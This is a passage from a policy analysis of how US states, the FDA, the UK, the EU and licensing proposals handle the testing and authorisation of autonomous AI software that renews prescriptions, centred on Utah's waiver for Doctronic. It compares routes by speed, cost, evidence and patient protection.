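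States can lower their standards because of lawsuits and federal demands, even when no rival state is trying to lure companies away. In the clearest recent case, Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one that no longer requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The developer xAI had sued to block the original law, the US Justice Department had supported the suit, and a presidential order had singled the law out as onerous. The governor had also had doubts about it from the start. Waivers may benefit from the same pressure. A January 2026 article in the National Law Review suggested that Utah's and Texas's programmes might satisfy federal officials who want "minimally burdensome" oversight of AI.

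### Whether one state's approval counts in another

Utah's waivers apply only in Utah, and none of these states automatically accepts another's AI waiver. A company that wants to renew prescriptions nationwide would need permission from each state. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI warned in Tanner's article that with 50 sets of rules, companies may decide smaller states are "not worth it".

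Manatt advises companies to ask for reciprocity, under which one state would accept another's approval if their requirements were similar. The Idaho and Iowa bills contained reciprocity provisions, and Connecticut's plan must examine whether a multistate sandbox is feasible. Sharing a programme could spare companies repeat applications and give researchers enough patients to detect less common harms.

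But full reciprocity would recreate the conditions that followed *Marquette*. Utah has about 1 per cent of the country's population. If every state accepted its approvals and patients used the software at similar rates everywhere, *s* would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.01. Companies would have a reason to seek approval in the most lenient state, which would collect the fees while patients elsewhere took most of the risk.

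States could get most of the benefit by sharing evidence instead of approvals. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact is a partial model. It speeds up doctors' applications but still requires a licence from each state where their patients are. An AI version could use one application and one set of safety measures, while letting each state set its own formulary and suspend the software for its own patients. Officials in Arizona could learn from Doctronic's results in Utah without having to accept Utah's judgement that the software was ready.

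## Other ways to test the same systems

A state that refuses a waiver has other ways to find out whether medical software works. A company can run a clinical trial or apply to the FDA, and some other countries have sandboxes that leave their main safety laws in force. Several American groups also want to license AI as a kind of clinician. Some of these routes could replace a waiver, and others would work best alongside one.

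### Clinical trials with ethics review

In a clinical trial, researchers give people a treatment under a written plan to learn whether it is safe and effective. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) normally has to approve the plan first. An IRB has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. They ask whether the researchers have kept the risks as low as a sound study allows, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to patients and science. Utah's AI office also weighs risks against benefits, but unlike an IRB, it has a duty to foster innovation.

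The board needs enough evidence to judge the risks before a trial begins, though no fixed amount is necessary. For prescribing software, that evidence might include the software's decisions on old cases that doctors had already reviewed.

Researchers running a trial must tell patients more than Doctronic's contract requires the company to disclose. They must explain the study's purpose, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives to taking part. If the study carries more than minimal risk, they must also say whether patients would get treatment or compensation for an injury. Federal rules forbid consent forms that make people give up their legal rights, or even appear to, so a trial's consent form could not have included Doctronic's original malpractice disclaimer or $200 damages cap.

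The researchers report unexpected problems to the board, which can suspend the study. Larger trials often have a separate committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. Otherwise the trial ends when it reaches its planned size. The trial gives the company evidence about the product but not permission to sell it.

Whether a sandbox pilot counts as research on human subjects depends on two sets of federal rules. The first, the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Utah's pilots seem to fit this definition because they have planned phases and measures, and the AI office says their main purpose is to gather evidence about what the permanent rule should be. That stated purpose makes it hard for the state to argue that it is only monitoring a service, as a clinic does when it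 checks its own error rate.

But the Common Rule generally applies only to research that the federal government conducts or funds, or that an institution has agreed to conduct under the same rules. A start-up funded by investors can run a test that meets the definition of research and still have no duty to seek ethics review.

The FDA's rules apply to any study that tests the safety or effectiveness of a medical device, whoever funds it. Whether they cover Doctronic therefore depends partly on whether its software is a device, which is still in dispute. If it is, the company could test it under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers use an unauthorised device on patients. A study that poses a serious risk needs approval from both the FDA and an IRB, and it may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. A less risky study needs only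 the IRB's approval. Federal law thus already offers something like a sandbox for devices, and it requires ethics review and informed consent.

However, neither an IRB nor the FDA can suspend a state's licensing law, so a trial of software that prescribes on its own would still need the state's permission. Utah could grant that permission through its waiver and require ethics review as a condition of the agreement.

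### The FDA's routes for devices

A company with a new type of low- or moderate-risk device can submit a De Novo request to the FDA. The agency reviews laboratory tests and, where necessary, clinical studies of the intended use. If it grants the request, later companies with similar devices can use a shorter route by comparing theirs with the first. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires more clinical evidence.

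The FDA aims to decide most De Novo requests within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. The standard fee was about $174,000 in fiscal year 2026, with a large discount for small businesses, but the studies can cost far more. Patients don't sign a consent form for an authorised device, although they can read its labelling and the FDA's published summary. The manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries. Authorisation has no end date, but the agency can withdraw it or seek a recall.

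Software companies want to change their products often, which is why Upstart gave up its no-action letter in finance. The FDA allows for this through predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will manage the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For prescribing software, a plan might cover better recognition of pill-bottle labels but exclude new drugs or a lower threshold for approving renewals. Utah could include similar plans in its agreements.

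As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A few generative tools have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives their makers more help and faster attention from reviewers but does not allow them to sell the tools.

In the FDA's TEMPO pilot, companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI agent that talks to patients by phone. TEMPO weakens the claim that generative AI has no federal route, but it is linked to a Medicare payment experiment for certain chronic conditions, so it is not open to every product. It also can't make software a licensed prescriber.

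In the August discussion paper, FDA officials acknowledged that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for ordinary device testing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. They proposed assessing competence instead, an idea the FDA says it took from physician training.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes two stages of testing. A company would first run the software on standard tests of its knowledge, safety and ability to handle unfamiliar cases. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, perhaps with actors playing patients or through "shadow deployment", in which the software makes decisions about real patients but nobody acts on those decisions. Shadow deployment would suit prescription renewals because patients would get the same care as before.

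The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Sandboxes involve much the same trade-off, but here one national regulator would set the terms. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

A formal policy may be a long way off. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance took years more, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But companies did not have to wait for all of it, because the FDA approved its first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had specifically authorised them. A company with good evidence could similarly become the first to win authorisation for generative AI.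 So far, "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

### Sandboxes that keep the safety law

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. The MHRA chooses the products, and companies work with its staff, health service experts and the private bodies that certify devices. They agree on a question that existing guidance doesn't settle and investigate it in a simulation, on stored data or in a real clinical setting. Devices in the sandbox still need approval before ordinary use, and patients keep the protections that apply in any other study or treatment. After the test, the company returns to the normal approval process with better evidence.

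The first round included Philips software that drafts the summary of a radiology report. The MHRA's published findings concentrate on explaining an AI's output to clinicians, detecting text it has invented, and noticing when its performance declines after launch. They mainly cover how to test such products, with little about whether patients did better. An American regulator could use these findings without exempting anyone from a rule.

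A British commission on medical AI has since proposed going further, with provisional authorisations that it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Companies would have to prove their products safe in real clinical settings under strict limits. *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) warns that much of the monitoring would fall to hospitals that are already short of staff and using old computer systems. Utah's pilots avoid that problem by making the company collect the data, but this leaves the state more dependent on the company's honesty.

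The European Union's AI Act treats sandboxes in four articles:

- **Article 57** requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. National authorities agree a plan with each company, supervise the test and can stop it if they find serious risks that the company can't reduce.
- **Article 58** covers how the sandboxes work, including applications, time limits and free access for small companies in most cases.
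- **Article 59** allows companies to reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain public purposes, such as detecting and treating disease, under strict conditions.
- **Article 60** covers real-world tests of some high-risk systems outside a sandbox.

A company that follows its plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the AI Act but remains liable for any damage it causes. At the end, it also receives a report it can use when seeking ordinary approval. The exemption from fines protects companies that make honest mistakes, whereas Utah's waiver lets a company do something otherwise illegal.

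Under Article 60, a test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decision. That last condition would be difficult to meet for autonomous prescribing, because a dose can't be reversed once a patient has taken it. As adopted in 2024, the article covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and leaves most tests of medical devices to the EU's device law, which has its own ethics review rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat its plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.

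Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to move that deadline to 2 August 2027 and to delay the main requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The EU's sandboxes are therefore more useful for their design than for their results.

Israel's health sandbox is also too new to have much of a record. *Healthcare AI sandbox points to the next regulatory test* (Sandle, 2026) treats it as a test case for autonomous medicine and argues that the public will trust the technology only with transparent evidence, robust oversight and clear accountability. Publishing results that companies would rather keep private would be a good early sign.

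### Licensing AI as a clinician

Bressman proposes licensing generative AI much as states license doctors, and compares Utah's approach to American medicine in the 19th century, when the quality of training varied wildly. The Flexner Report of 1910 exposed those differences, and national bodies later set fairly uniform standards, although states still issue the licences. Bressman wants a central body to define the skills AI needs and to develop tests for risks that human doctors rarely pose.

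Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would first have to match the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, a new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would license it for a defined task in a defined setting. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

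The two proposals differ over exams, since Bressman thinks passing a board-style test is no longer a meaningful benchmark. Both views can be partly right. Failing an exam is a good reason to reject an AI, but many current models would pass, so the supervised period would have to provide most of the evidence. That period is much like the first phase of Utah's pilots, except that a national body would decide what counts as good enough. Bergman's example is also more cautious than Utah's plans, because the AI could take a history and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

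Bergman would discourage states from certifying clinical competence themselves. But Congress would first have to create the federal office, and it has not passed even the much simpler Healthy Technology Act.

States could act sooner under the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It would license companies that provide clinical services through AI, up to fully autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, except for controlled substances. The head of the state's licensing division would make the decisions, advised by a nine-member board. New companies would start with a provisional licence, usually for two years. A full licence would require them to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician and meet the state's published safety benchmarks.

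The division would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and 90 more to decide, or 120 if an ethics review was necessary. If the division missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. That licence would last 90 days or until officials decided, whichever came first.

Deadlines are a reasonable answer to slow regulators, and the FDA's rules for device studies include one too. But if the FDA doesn't object in time, a high-risk device study still needs an ethics board's approval. Under the model act, an autonomous prescriber could begin treating patients before any official had finished judging its evidence. A safer default would be to refund the fee or let the company treat patients only with a doctor approving each decision.

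The act has some good protections. Patients would have to acknowledge that they were dealing with an AI without routine human oversight. Companies would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for closing down, and would have to report adverse events. Each applicant would also have to declare whether its data collection was research on human subjects, and a state ethicist would check the declaration. Utah's statute has no such step, but the legislature could easily add one.

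Other provisions weaken these protections. Officials could cap the number of patients during the provisional period, but a company could exceed the cap to treat anyone living in a federally designated shortage area, if the patient consented and a physician provided a referral or attestation. Most Utah counties have a shortage in at least some areas, so the exception could cover many people. It would also do little for patients who can't find a physician to sign the form. Companies would have to keep a copy of every version of their software for two years so that officials could replay a decision, but they would not have to keep parts they couldn't access, such as another company's language model, which is the most important part of many generative products.

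Under the bill, any rule that significantly restricted what licensed AI could do would need the support of two-thirds of the board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. These requirements would guard against doctors shutting out a competitor, but would also make it hard to act on an early warning. During the provisional period, patients would be told that "liability for non-economic damages may be limited under State law". ALEC posted its version of the bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft for its members to debate. The AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reported in *Healthcare workers warn* that nurses and physicians feared the bill would weaken patient protections.

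The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea that software can hold a physician's licence, a position it stated in November in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The AMA says the policies its delegates adopted in June describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Under those policies, AI that diagnoses or prescribes must work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

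The association's October framework for AI agents is slightly more permissive. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), it includes four questions about which tasks an AI may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable. The framework also uses the word "licensure", which a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". So the AMA might accept permission for a particular task, such as renewing prescriptions for cholesterol drugs, while opposing a new class of provider. It has not explained how an AI with such permission could work autonomously and still be only an assistive tool. The AMA also wants the FDA to oversee generative AI according to its risks.

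### How a waiver compares

| Route | Speed | Cost | Strength of evidence | Protection for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State waiver | Months | Low for the company, but officials need time to supervise | Weak without a comparison group | Depends on the contract and how well the state enforces it |
| Clinical trial | Weeks or months for ethics review, then often years | High | Strong for common benefits and harms, weak for rare ones | Independent review, full consent and rules for stopping |
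| FDA review | Months of review after any studies | High | Usually good for the stated use | National standards, mandatory reports and recalls |
| Sandbox under existing safety law | Months, followed by ordinary approval | Moderate | Good on how to test, limited so far on outcomes | Main safety law still applies |
| Federal AI licence (proposed) | Years, because Congress must act | High at first | Potentially good, if the supervised period is demanding | Common standards and regular renewal |
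| Cicero's state licence (proposed) | About four months, or a provisional licence by default | Moderate | Potentially weak at launch | Insurance and disclosure, but limits on new restrictions |

A waiver is the fastest existing route, and the only one that directly removes the state's ban on unlicensed practice. The best argument for waivers is that a company could meet every federal requirement and still need one. FDA authorisation alone, for example, would not let Doctronic's software prescribe in Utah.

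The claim that useful systems have no workable federal route is weaker. Companies with generative products, apparently including Doctronic, have mostly avoided that route. Nobody has shown that it is closed, though it may be slow and uncertain. If a company applied and the FDA declined to review the product or took too long to respond, the case for a state test would be much stronger.

Supporters also argue that delay hurts patients. The Cicero Institute calls shortages and long waits "present harms, not hypothetical ones", which is true, but the size of the harm matters. Nobody knows how often Doctronic's mistakes, or the treatment gaps it could prevent, seriously harm patients. As an illustration, suppose software could prevent a gap in treatment for 10,000 people a year, and such gaps seriously harm one person in 500. Waiting two years for better evidence would then lead to 40 serious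 injuries. If the software's mistakes seriously harmed one patient in 250, launching it immediately would cause 80 over the same two years.

Delay also does less harm when patients can use the service while doctors check it, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot. Patients would still get their drugs if that phase ran for another year. The extension would mainly cost the company money, though some patients might wait longer for an answer. Most of the harm from delay therefore falls on people the company could not afford to serve with doctors involved, and a state could give them priority in the later phases. Doctronic's service is open to Utah adults whether or not they have a doctor.

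### Matching the route to the risk

The FDA's two considerations are also a sensible basis for choosing a testing route: how much the software does on its own and what happens if it is wrong. Who reads the output matters too, because patients are less likely than clinicians to recognise a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

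| If the software makes a mistake | Example | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician can easily catch it before it affects the patient | Drafting a renewal for a doctor to approve | Ordinary professional rules, with FDA review where the software is a device |
| The harm is usually mild and reversible | Renewing allergy tablets or a mild acne cream without prior review | A state waiver with a small formulary and gradual stages |
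| The harm can be serious but is uncommon or slow to develop | Renewing antidepressants or drugs for blood pressure | A waiver combined with ethics review, informed consent and a comparison group |
| The harm can be sudden or permanent | Renewing blood thinners or assessing chest pain without prior review | A trial and FDA review before the software acts alone |

These categories depend on the patient as well as the drug. Lisinopril is a routine blood pressure tablet for most people, but it can seriously harm a fetus, so software that failed to ask about pregnancy would belong in a higher category than its formulary suggests. Scale also matters. A waiver may be reasonable for 1,000 people in one state, where a recall means contacting only those people. Once a company wants to treat patients across the country, even a low-risk product needs national standards, because the same mistake could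 reach millions of people before any one state had enough cases to notice it.
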